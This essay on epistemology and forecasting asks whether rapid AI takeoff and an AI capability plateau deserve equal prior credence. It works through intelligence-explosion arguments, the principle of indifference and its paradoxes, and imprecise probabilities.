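# Is equal weight on rapid AI takeoff and an AI capability plateau a defensible prior?

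## The two hypotheses and what equal weight means

Researchers use "human-level AI" to mean, roughly, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does people's intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people do and at a similar cost. Rapid takeoff, or takeoff for short, is the hypothesis that after AI reaches human level, its capabilities grow much faster than before because AI is improving AI. The system and its copies would join the effort to build better systems. A capability plateau, or plateau, is the hypothesis that after AI reaches human level, its capabilities stop rising, or nearly stop, for a long time. This might happen because whatever brought AI to human level could take it no further.

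Because nobody has seen either a rapid AI takeoff or a capability plateau, some people conclude that the two deserve the same probability. Probability here means credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a stated body of evidence into account, and it may already reflect other evidence. For example, a prior held before seeing this year's measurements of AI research may reflect two centuries of industrial history. Anyone who proposes an equal-weight prior, one that gives takeoff and plateau the same credence, therefore has to say which evidence it does not yet take into account.

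All these credences about what happens next are conditional on human-level AI existing, and that condition changes the numbers a lot. Someone might divide belief equally among 100 possible futures. In 40 of them AI stalls short of human level, in 10 it plateaus soon after reaching human level, in 20 it takes off, and in 30 it reaches human level and keeps improving at a moderate pace. Stalls and plateaus together outnumber takeoffs by 50 to 20. Once human-level AI exists, the 40 early stalls are ruled out, and takeoffs outnumber plateaus by 20 to 10.

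Much of the writing about an AI plateau concerns those early stalls. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes a future in which progress stops at roughly the level of late 2025. In the "Plateau" scenario from the think tank CFG, AI settles into useful but narrow applications and never achieves general intelligence. An obstacle from such a scenario, such as a shortage of training data, supports a plateau after human level only if it would still constrain a system that had already overcome it once.

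### Good's argument for takeoff

The case for takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", a line Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which each system builds a successor that is better than itself at AI research.

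Takeoff starts from a machine at human level, rather than far above it as in Good's argument, but running many copies can make up the difference. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many expert-level AI researchers a single company could run on the chips it already has. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about half a million of them on a task that fills a researcher's working day. That is enough for about 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than current ones, which is far from certain, but it explains why human-level AI might be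 enough to start a takeoff.

The loop starts when AI systems become as good at AI research as the developer's staff, and the developer runs a great many of them. This larger workforce finds better algorithms, better training data and cheaper ways to run models. The same chips can then support more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, who work on the next round of improvements. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because this loop doesn't require new factories. A new chip takes years to reach a data centre, while a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once.

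Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion may fail to follow if good ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something that AI labour cannot supply. Chan and colleagues give examples of such shortages: experiments need computing power, training needs data, some research tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more, however well people or machines plan it.

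Much of the quantitative debate is about the first worry, that ideas get harder to find, and about one measure of it, the returns to research, r. This is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If research is fully automated and computing power is fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each round of improvement adds research capacity faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps a steady pace when r is exactly 1 and slows when r is below 1. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits. So if r were above 1 today, we would know that the loop speeds up, but very little about how far it gets before it stops.

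### The symmetry argument

By contrast, the advocate of equal weight appeals only to how little anyone knows and makes no forecast. The argument has no standard published form, so the following is a reconstruction.

1. Nobody has observed AI progress beyond the human level, so takeoff and plateau are both speculative.
2. The available evidence favours neither of them over the other.
3. Possibilities between which the evidence does not discriminate deserve equal credence.
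4. Therefore takeoff and plateau deserve equal credence.

Premise 2 asserts what philosophers call evidential symmetry. Premise 3 is the principle of indifference, which is known for giving different answers depending on how people divide up the same possibilities.

Read quickly, premise 1 seems to deliver premise 2, and I suspect most of the argument's appeal comes from that slide.

Calling both hypotheses speculative does not show that the evidence supports them equally, because even scarce evidence can favour one over the other. Nobody has observed the year 2100, for example, but a world population in the billions is far more likely that year than one in the hundreds. Premise 2 therefore needs a separate defence based on the evidence.

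Published writers come close to the argument without making it. *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a blog essay, frames the debate as a choice between continued rapid growth past human level and a plateau near it, then advises against counting on the plateau. Hobbs and colleagues judge the evidence too thin to discount any of their four scenarios, which range from stalling to accelerating, and they assign no probabilities. Two of the economists behind the Cunningham paper, in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), list several bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to peter out. They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. These claims are all weaker than premise 2, because a forecaster who cannot rule out an outcome may still give it a probability of only 5 per cent.

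### Four readings of "equal weight"

Taken literally, equal weight means a credence of 0.5 in takeoff and 0.5 in plateau. Credences over a partition, a set of mutually exclusive cases that covers every possibility, must add up to 1, so this reading leaves no credence for any other outcome. Redefining plateau as "no takeoff" would make the two cases cover every possibility. But the claim would then be different and much less striking, because a world in which AI keeps improving at its usual rate for thirty years would count as a plateau.

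Someone who considers more than two outcomes might instead give each an equal share. With the four scenarios in Hobbs and colleagues, stalling and accelerating would still have equal weight, but at 0.25 each instead of 0.5, and slower and continued progress would split the remaining half. The size of the shares depends on whose list of outcomes one uses. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, groups five scenarios under three trajectories (progress has slowed, continued or taken off), and only one of the five is a takeoff. Takeoff would get a fifth if each scenario had an equal share and a third if each trajectory did. GO-Science proposes neither weighting, and it warns that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive.

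A near-even split can also come from weighing evidence. A reader of Chan and colleagues might note that the historical estimates of r centre above 1 but are very uncertain, and that the evidence on computing power is mixed, and settle close to 0.5. This reader should respond to the same argument differently from someone who chose 0.5 out of ignorance. Suppose the paper's evidence is three times as probable if takeoff is true as if plateau is true (a likelihood ratio of 3) and, for simplicity, that no other outcome is possible. Someone who started at 0.5 out of ignorance should move to 0.75 after reading the paper, but someone whose 0.5 already takes the paper into account should stay there, because moving would count the same evidence twice. To change the second person's mind, a critic has to dispute how they weighed the evidence or offer new evidence.

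Finally, equal weight may mean giving both hypotheses equal attention. GO-Science offers its scenarios for stress-testing government plans and does not assess how likely they are. A department can spend equal time on each scenario without believing them equally probable. How much attention a scenario deserves also depends on how much harm it could do and how much warning it would give. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by the AI developer Anthropic, includes "for completeness" a future in which progress stalls, but calls it unlikely. Anthropic also worries less about that future because a stall would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

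### Outcomes that the pair leaves out

Capabilities could also grow steadily, which is neither a rapid takeoff nor a plateau. If r is below 1, software progress fades when computing power is held fixed, but companies keep buying chips, so capabilities might keep growing at about the old rate.

A modest one-off speed-up, in which automation makes research a few times faster and the pace then holds, also fits neither hypothesis. The future that Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading into is harder to place. In that future, AI does much of the development work while people still choose directions and judge results. Efficiency gains compound, but the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace. Human code review has already become one of those steps at Anthropic. If the limit keeps AI progress to a few times its old pace, this future falls between the two hypotheses. If progress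 becomes much faster than that, it is a takeoff with people still in charge. A one-off speed-up can also be large enough to count as a takeoff. Ord considers a case in which AI speeds up progress tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, so each year brings a decade of progress. That meets the definition of takeoff above, even though progress does not keep accelerating.

Over a long enough period, the two hypotheses can also both be true. A takeoff that runs into physical limits ends in a plateau, as in Ord's sketch of an intelligence explosion. If every takeoff ends this way, then every future in which AI takes off is also one in which it plateaus at some point after human level, so a plateau must be at least as probable as a takeoff. An even split between the two therefore makes sense only if the hypotheses specify a date.

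The rapid takeoff hypothesis also needs a stated size, because authors use "intelligence explosion" for very different events. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for the compression of years of progress into months or less. Ten times the present pace of progress is a convenient threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at its historical central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times its present pace about a year and a half after full automation, so that five weeks would bring what now takes a year.

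The table below covers the five years from the day AI reaches human level. A "year's worth" of progress is the average annual gain over the three years before that day. The cut-offs are stipulations, and the table assumes that AI's own research would cause any tenfold pace.

| Outcome | Progress in the five years after human level | Average pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | At least 10 years' worth within some twelve-month span | At least tenfold during that span |
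| Limited speed-up | No such span; 10 years' worth or more in total | Twofold to tenfold |
| Steady growth | No such span; from 2.5 up to 10 years' worth in total | Half to double |
| Slowdown | From 0.5 up to 2.5 years' worth in total | A tenth to a half |
| Plateau | Less than 0.5 years' worth in total | Under a tenth |

A takeoff that flattens out in the fourth year still counts as a takeoff, and a plateau that a new idea breaks in the seventh year still counts as a plateau. The rows are mutually exclusive and cover every case, provided that people agree beforehand on how to measure capability, which is harder than it sounds. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. On the odds scale, each year's gain is much larger than the last, so ordinary progress would soon look like a takeoff.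 The table therefore needs a scale on which progress before human level was roughly linear.

Giving takeoff and plateau the same credence leaves open how much credence each one gets. A person can put 0.5 on each, or 0.2, or 0.01, and spread the rest over the other three of the five rows. At 0.5 those three rows get nothing, so that person should be willing to bet at any odds that AI will not keep improving at its previous rate.

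## Arguments from ignorance and the principle of indifference

The third premise of the symmetry argument, the principle of indifference, is about two centuries old. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which people are equally uncertain (quoted in Norton 2008, *Ignorance and Indifference*). The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In his version, if we know of no reason to prefer one of several alternatives, they are all equally probable relative to what we know. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces should therefore give each face a probability of one sixth.

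Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) gives a short argument for the principle of indifference. Suppose a probability measures how much reason a person has to believe something. Anyone with more reason to believe A than B has a reason to prefer A, so someone with no reason to prefer either must have equal reason to believe both. The argument assumes that any two amounts of reason can be compared, which Keynes denied. If some probabilities can't be compared, a person could have no reason to prefer either takeoff or plateau and still be wrong to call them equally probable.

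People can lack a reason to prefer either alternative because they have no evidence, or because they have a lot of evidence and it balances. A coin that nobody has tossed illustrates the first case, and a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses illustrates the second. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which comes from spreading credence evenly over every possible bias of the coin, the probability of heads after *j* heads in *n* tosses is (*j* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is 1/2 for both coins. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the probability of another head rises to 4/5 for the new coin and to 504/1,005, or 50.1 per cent, for the old one. Similarly, someone who has weighed dozens of estimates of r, the returns to research, should barely change their view after reading one more of the same kind, while someone who has read none may change theirs a lot.

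Keynes's revised principle of indifference requires any relevant evidence about one alternative to have a counterpart for the other, and it counts knowledge of what the alternatives mean as evidence. Applying it takes some judgement even in textbook cases. A person drawing from an urn of black and white balls can treat the colours as irrelevant, but not if they are drawing with a magnet and the black balls are iron and the white ones tin. Takeoff and plateau differ in many known ways. For example, a rapid takeoff requires AI labour to speed up AI research a great deal, while a plateau requires nearly every route to further progress to close. Anyone who applies the principle to them has to judge that these differences are irrelevant, and ignorance doesn't help them make that judgement.

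### The cube factory

The best-known objection is that the principle gives several answers to the same question. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and asks how probable it is that a cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less if nothing else is known about the factory.

| Measurement | All cubes | Cubes with edges up to 1 cm | Probability |
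|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes. A person with no reason to favour one length over another also has no reason to favour one area or volume over another, but spreading probability evenly over lengths spreads it unevenly over areas. Half the range of lengths lies below 1 centimetre, but cubes that small account for only a quarter of the range of areas.

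The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a geometrical version in the nineteenth century. He asked how likely a chord drawn at random in a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/2 if probability is spread evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, 1/3 if it is spread evenly over the position of one end relative to the other, and 1/4 if it is spread evenly over the position of the midpoint within the circle.

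Many writers reply that these questions are incomplete and cannot be answered until someone specifies what is random. Van Fraassen thinks this reply gives up the principle altogether. The principle was meant to supply probabilities where information is missing, and someone who already knows which quantity to spread credence over does not need it.

### The same test applied to r

Progress accelerates if r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research effort, is above 1. Suppose someone wants the chance of this and knows only that r lies between 1/4 and 4. They could describe the same fact equally well using 1/r, the number of effort doublings per doubling of efficiency, which also lies between 1/4 and 4.

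| Spread credence evenly over | Whole range | Part of the range where r is above 1 | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1/4 to 4 (length 3.75) | 1 to 4 (length 3) | 3 ÷ 3.75 = 80% |
| 1/r | 1/4 to 4 (length 3.75) | 1/4 to 1 (length 0.75) | 0.75 ÷ 3.75 = 20% |
| log₂ r | −2 to 2 (length 4) | 0 to 2 (length 2) | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |

Keynes used a contradiction of the same form, with the volume of a given mass of a substance and its density in place of r and 1/r. Both r and 1/r arise naturally in a simple model of the software loop. If AI's research effort is proportional to its software efficiency, then each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(r − 1), and each doubling of efficiency multiplies it by 2^(1 − 1/r). A modeller who tracks effort will want to spread credence over r, and one who tracks efficiency will want to spread it over 1/r.

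The 50 per cent figure, which looks like a fair compromise and would suit an advocate of equal weight, depends on a range with as many doublings below 1 as above it. If r instead lay between 1/2 and 4, an even spread over log r would give a 67 per cent chance of acceleration, while an even spread over r would give 86 per cent and one over 1/r would give 43 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about r has no grounds for choosing either the range or the scale.

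A justified 50 per cent credence that r exceeds 1 would still not support 50 per cent credence in rapid takeoff, because an r slightly above 1 might produce only a modest speed-up before returns fall.

### Adding and splitting outcomes

The principle has the same problem with short lists of outcomes. In Keynes's example, someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book might think it is as likely to be red as not, and so give "red" a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" also get 1/2 each, and the three add up to more than 1. Dividing credence equally among all the colours avoids this, but the answer then depends on which colours are listed.

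| How someone divides the possibilities | Takeoff | Plateau | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff; plateau | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Takeoff; steady growth; plateau | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Takeoff; steady growth; plateau mainly for lack of computing power; plateau mainly for lack of data; plateau for any other reason | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Takeoff through software alone; takeoff that also needs better chips; steady growth; plateau | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

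Adding steady growth as a third outcome lowers the probabilities of takeoff and plateau but keeps them equal. Splitting plateau into three causes, each given the same weight as takeoff, makes plateau three times as probable as takeoff, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Keynes gives a similar case of a man who comes from either France or the British Isles. Splitting the British Isles into Great Britain and Ireland seems to make him twice as likely to come from there as from France, but the number of parts we can name in a place is no evidence of how many people live there. Similarly, a list of obstacles to AI progress may be long only because people have written a lot about obstacles.

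Some ways of dividing the possibilities are plainly unreasonable. Huemer considers the chance that an unknown playing card is the four of clubs. Dividing the cards into threes, fours and everything else, then dividing the fours into clubs and non-clubs, gives 1/6 instead of 1/52 if the options at each step get equal weight. Nobody is tempted to do this, because the 52 cards are the obvious units. AI's possible futures have no such obvious units, and every row of the table above is a reasonable starting point for discussion.

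Keynes proposed that the principle of indifference should not apply to two alternatives if either splits into further possible alternatives of the same form. The rule permits equal weight on each face of a die, since no face is made up of smaller faces. It excludes "red" and "not red", because "not red" includes black and blue. It excludes takeoff and plateau for a similar reason, as each divides into versions with different causes, speeds and durations. Redefining plateau as "no takeoff" doesn't help, since Keynes thought his rule excluded any pairing of a claim with its denial.

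Norton doubts that a rule of this kind can save the principle of indifference. Even if some feature makes one way of dividing the possibilities the right one, a person who is ignorant enough won't know what that feature is, and the contradictions return.

### Using symmetry to choose the scale

The physicist E. T. Jaynes was more hopeful. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he argued that two versions of a problem should have the same answer if they differ only in ways that the problem leaves open. For example, if a stick is tossed onto a circle whose size and exact position are unspecified, the answer should stay the same when the circle is slightly larger or further to the left. Only one way of distributing the chords passes this test, and it gives Bertrand's problem the answer 1/2.

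The credences we assign to a cube's size should not depend on whether we measure it in centimetres or inches. This requirement leads to an even spread over the logarithm of the edge length, so the interval from 1 to 2 gets the same credence as the interval from 2 to 4. Van Fraassen shows that this spread gives consistent answers for lengths and areas, provided that the range excludes zero. If edges lie between 1 and 3 centimetres, the chance that an edge is shorter than 2 centimetres is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63 per cent. Face areas then lie between 1 and 9 square centimetres, and the chance that an area is below 4 is log 4 ÷ log 9, which is also 63 per cent.

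This argument does not carry over to r, so it does not show that 50 per cent is the right answer. r is a number of doublings per doubling, so it has no units and stays the same if we count in triplings instead. We therefore cannot use a change of units to decide how to spread credence over r. Multiplying r by 3 changes the world rather than its description, since it can turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

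Another possibility is to exchange r and 1/r. Norton gives an example in which this exchange is exact. A glass holds water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water then lies in the same range, so swapping the two words leaves the description unchanged. An even spread over the logarithm of the ratio respects this symmetry, but Norton points out that countless other distributions do too. For r, one of them is an even spread over r/(1 + r). It gives a 22 per cent chance that r exceeds 2, while an even spread over the logarithm gives 25 per cent, but any distribution with this symmetry gives exactly a 50 per cent chance that r exceeds 1.

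The even split for r would follow if research effort and software efficiency were as interchangeable as the words "water" and "wine", but we know that research effort produces efficiency gains, and we know a good deal about how researchers work and what they cost. Norton makes a similar objection to Jaynes's argument from units. If two experimenters time the same process, one in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the one using seconds will get numbers 60 times as large, so they aren't in quite the same state of knowledge.

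The method also fails in some simple cases. Van Fraassen considers a 10 cubic centimetre mixture of water and wine, with at least 1 cubic centimetre of each, and asks for the chance that at least half is water. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of water's share gives 27 per cent, while spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water gives 50 per cent. According to van Fraassen, Jaynes accepted that the principle remains ambiguous in this case, and wrote that from complete ignorance alone "we cannot hope to obtain any definite prior distribution".

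In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel concludes that Jaynes's symmetry requirement doesn't resolve the paradox for chords, and that the paradox still refutes the principle. Shackel also rejects being indifferent between the rival scales. For r, this would mean averaging 80, 20 and 50 per cent, which gives 50. But adding r² to the list, which by itself gives 94 per cent, raises the average to 61, so the choice of scales to average is as arbitrary as the original choice of a scale.

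### Evidential symmetry

The philosopher Roger White defended the principle in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) by attributing the paradoxes to a different mistake. White's argument concerns a square of unknown size, but it also applies to r. Dividing the range from 1/4 to 4 into five slices, each 0.75 wide, puts exactly the values below 1 in the lowest slice. Suppose that the evidence favours none of the slices over any other and, as the logarithmic scale suggests, does not favour r above 1 over r below 1.

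These two judgements conflict. "Between 1 and 1.75" is as well supported as "below 1" according to the judgement about slices, and "below 1" is as well supported as "between 1 and 4" according to the judgement about halves. Together they imply that the evidence supports "between 1 and 1.75" just as well as "between 1 and 4", which seems absurd, since the wider range contains the narrower one and many other live possibilities. The argument does not use numerical credences or the principle of indifference. White concludes that at least one of the judgements of symmetry was false to begin with, so the principle is not to blame.

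This is a good defence of premise 3, but it makes premise 2 harder to support. A person can feel that they have no reason to favour either side and be wrong about whether their evidence is symmetric. If that can happen with r, it can happen with takeoff and plateau. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (Gallow, 2022) separates two principles. The weaker one, which Gallow attributes to Keynes and White, requires equal credence in claims that are evidentially symmetric. The stronger one adds that, without evidence, all the possibilities a person recognises are symmetric. Someone arguing from "nobody knows" to an even split needs the stronger principle.

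Norton accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd. People who know nothing about r are just as ignorant about whether it lies between 1 and 1.75 as about whether it lies between 1 and 4. On Norton's view, every claim that is neither certain nor impossible should get the same "ignorance" value, including the narrower claims that make up a broader one. Probabilities can't be assigned this way, because the probability of the wider range is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Norton therefore keeps the principle of indifference and gives up the assumption that a state of ignorance is a probability distribution.

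On this view, a credence of 0.5 in takeoff expresses too much knowledge. It requires the probabilities of takeoff with and without a major advance in chips to add up to 0.5, and a completely ignorant person has no basis for that constraint. A drawback of the view is that its single value for ignorance gives little guidance on what to do or how to bet. Eva (2019) notes in *Principles of Indifference* that most philosophers reject the principle as a requirement of ideal rationality, and that some have tried to save it by using sets of probabilities instead of single numbers.

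### Avoiding the worst inaccuracy

Richard Pettigrew's *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016) derives the principle of indifference from the goal of accuracy, without appealing to symmetry. Ideal credences would be 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and a person's inaccuracy is the squared distance of their credences from that ideal (Pettigrew 2018, *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*). Suppose someone puts *p* on takeoff and 1 − *p* on plateau, and one of the two must happen. Their inaccuracy is 2(1 − *p*)² if AI takes off and 2*p*² if it plateaus.

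With *p* at 0.5, the inaccuracy is 0.5 whatever happens. With *p* at 0.8, it is 0.08 if AI takes off and 1.28 if AI plateaus. Pettigrew then adds maximin, a rule that ranks options by their worst possible result. Equal credences have the best worst case, so a person who follows the rule will adopt them.

Pettigrew calls this "an extreme sort of risk aversion". Someone who followed maximin in everyday life would refuse a bet that pays £1 billion if the sun rises tomorrow and costs £1 if it doesn't. It isn't obvious why anyone should form beliefs this way, particularly if they think one error is far more likely than the other.

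The argument also needs a starting list of possibilities, and it supports an even spread over any list. A person who divides r into five equal slices gets an 80 per cent chance that r exceeds 1, and one who does the same with 1/r gets 20 per cent. If AI grows steadily, someone who put 0.5 on takeoff and 0.5 on plateau has an inaccuracy of 0.5² + 0.5² + 1² = 1.5. Someone who put 0.2 on each of the five outcomes set out earlier has an inaccuracy of 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8, whichever outcome occurs. Pettigrew's argument therefore counts against splitting all credence between takeoff and plateau once a person admits that steady growth is possible.

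Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that credences based on Pettigrew's version of the principle make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose that in each of the ten years after AI reaches human level, progress is either fast or slow. Someone might give equal credence to all 1,024 possible sequences of fast and slow years. If the first nine years turn out fast, two sequences remain, one ending in a fast year and one in a slow year. These still have equal credence, so nine years of evidence would not have changed what this person expects in the tenth.

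Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, responds to the objection by weakening the original claim. In this later account, rationality permits uniform priors, including those that prevent learning, but doesn't demand them. An advocate of equal weight could use this position to defend their own prior, but not to criticise somebody who starts with 0.2 or 0.7 on takeoff.

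### Spreading credence over causes

Huemer avoids the problem of learning by spreading credence evenly over whatever explains the outcomes. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance of being fast. That chance helps explain the sequence of fast and slow years, so Huemer would spread credence evenly over its possible values, from 0 to 1, and calculate the probabilities of the sequences from that. This gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of another fast year after nine in a row is 10/11.

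The general rule is to apply the principle of indifference at the level that explains the others. One of Huemer's examples is a 100-mile drive that took between one and two hours. Spreading probability evenly over the duration gives a probability of 1/2 that the drive took less than an hour and a half, while spreading it evenly over the average speed gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because the driver's speed determines how long the journey takes.

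Neither r nor 1/r explains the other, because they describe the same fact. Huemer allows for such cases and suggests that the probabilities may then be indeterminate. The alternative is to look for more basic causes. Suppose that r is the ratio of two more basic quantities, *a* and *b*, where *a* measures how strongly progress responds to extra research effort and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If each could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and credence is spread evenly and independently over both, r has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 1. If *b* could be as high as 2, the chance falls to 25 per cent. Using more basic quantities makes the question more sensible, but the answer still depends on their ranges, which can't be derived from ignorance.

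In another of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green ones, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. Splitting the probability evenly between "on" and "off" gives the lamp a 1/2 chance of being on. The sensible answer is 1/3, because the marble's colour determines whether the lamp is on. Takeoff and plateau are like the states of the lamp, because whichever happens will result from other facts, such as the returns to research and the supply of chips. Under Huemer's rule, probabilities are assigned to those facts first.

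A toy version uses three yes-or-no questions: whether r is above 1, whether research runs short of computing power for experiments, and whether the world's supply of chips keeps growing. The answers combine in eight ways. A combination counts as a takeoff if r is above 1 and research doesn't run short of computing power. Of the other six, the three in which the chip supply stops growing count as plateaus, which overstates the number of plateaus because some of these would only be slowdowns. Giving each combination equal weight puts the probability of takeoff at 2/8 and of plateau at 3/8. If we add a fourth question, whether governments halt AI development, and count every halt as a plateau, takeoff falls to 2/16 and plateau rises to 11/16.

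These numbers are no more trustworthy than the original 50–50, since they depend on which causes someone happens to think of. Huemer discusses a problem of this kind, in which chemists might spread credence over arrangements of atoms and later discover that atoms have parts. He suggests using the deepest level one knows about and revising one's credences if a deeper one is discovered. For AI, the probability of takeoff could then change a lot because somebody thought of a new possible cause, even without any evidence about it yet.

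### Whether ignorance favours this pair

Ignorance does justify an even split in a very artificial case. Suppose someone learns that exactly one of two hypotheses, X and Y, is true, but nothing about their content. Swapping the labels would change nothing this person knows, so equal credence seems right on any of the views above that represent ignorance with a single probability. If they then learn that X is a rapid takeoff and Y is a plateau, the labels are no longer interchangeable, because they now know what each hypothesis would require.

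An advocate of equal weight might reply that the two hypotheses are still mirror images, a large speed-up and an equally large slowdown. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI progress after human level settles into a constant pace between a hundredth of the old pace and a hundred times it. Takeoff means at least ten times the old pace, and plateau means less than a tenth of it. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the pace gives each hypothesis 25 per cent and leaves the other half for everything in between. This is probably the strongest case for equal weight from ignorance alone, and it supports 25 per cent each rather than 50.

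The result has the same weaknesses as the 50 per cent for r. An even spread over the pace itself gives takeoff 90 per cent and plateau less than 0.1 per cent. An even spread over the time AI takes to make what used to be a year's progress reverses those figures. On the logarithmic scale, the equal weight depends on a lower limit that nobody has defended. If the slowest possible pace is a thousandth of the old one, takeoff gets 20 per cent and plateau 40. A logarithmic scale also cannot include a pace of zero, so it excludes a complete halt, the clearest case of a plateau.

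## Ranges of probability instead of a single number

An even spread over r, the returns to research, gives an 80 per cent chance that r exceeds 1, while an even spread over 1/r gives 20 per cent. Someone who is ignorant about r has no reason to prefer either scale. They could decline to choose and hold an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions instead of one. If they keep both answers and everything in between, their credence runs from 20 to 80 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one precise view. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled opinion where they differ.

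The philosopher James Joyce recommends this for the situation that the symmetry argument describes. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), he argues that people whose evidence is incomplete, or equally ambiguous on both sides, should "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all" rather than give each side the same probability. The statistician Peter Walley had argued in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) that beliefs about a claim should be indeterminate when there is little evidence about it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes both in order to disagree, but stresses that their point is not about human limitations, since on their view a being with unlimited computing power and the same thin evidence would also be wrong to settle on 0.5.

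The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Jake Chandler with an argument for ranges based on the problem with r and 1/r. Someone who suspends judgement about r should also suspend judgement about 1/r, which describes the same fact, and so should treat equally wide intervals of each quantity alike. No single probability function can do this for both, because an even spread over r is an uneven spread over 1/r, but the set of all probability functions can.

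Ranges also arise when a person has precise credences in two claims but no idea how the claims are connected. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 that r is above 1 and 0.5 that research has enough computing power, and thinks that takeoff happens if and only if both are true. If the two claims are independent, the probability of takeoff is 0.3. If they overlap as much as those credences allow, it is 0.5, and if they overlap as little as possible, it is 0.1. To pick a single number between 0.1 and 0.5, this person would have to assume a connection they have no evidence for.

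### The weight of evidence

Joyce's case for ranges starts with two coins, one that a person knows is fair and one of unknown bias. A single credence function assigns 0.5 to heads for both. Joyce would keep 0.5 for the fair coin and use the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second coin, because the person has a lot of relevant evidence about the fair coin and almost none about the second.

Keynes called this difference weight. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a claim, but it always adds weight, because the conclusion then has "a more substantial basis". Peden (2018) notes that Keynes's own phrase was "weight of argument", and that "weight of evidence" has other meanings, including the lawyer's sense of which side the evidence supports. In Keynes's sense, evidence can have great weight while supporting both sides equally. Keynes also denied that all probabilities have numerical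 values, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* lists him among the thinkers sympathetic to imprecise belief. His examples of matters with "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability" included the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention.

A defender of single numbers can reply that the weight of evidence already affects how a person learns, since the same run of heads moves the credence for an untested coin far more than the credence for a well-tested one. This seems right about learning, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the well-tested coin today, when both credences are 0.5.

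Many people do have such preferences. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and many of the same people prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable. A set of probability functions fits both if it puts red at exactly 1/3 and blue anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and if people dislike bets whose probabilities they don't know. But this is weak evidence about rationality. Some experiments find the pattern less often, and the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged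 it.

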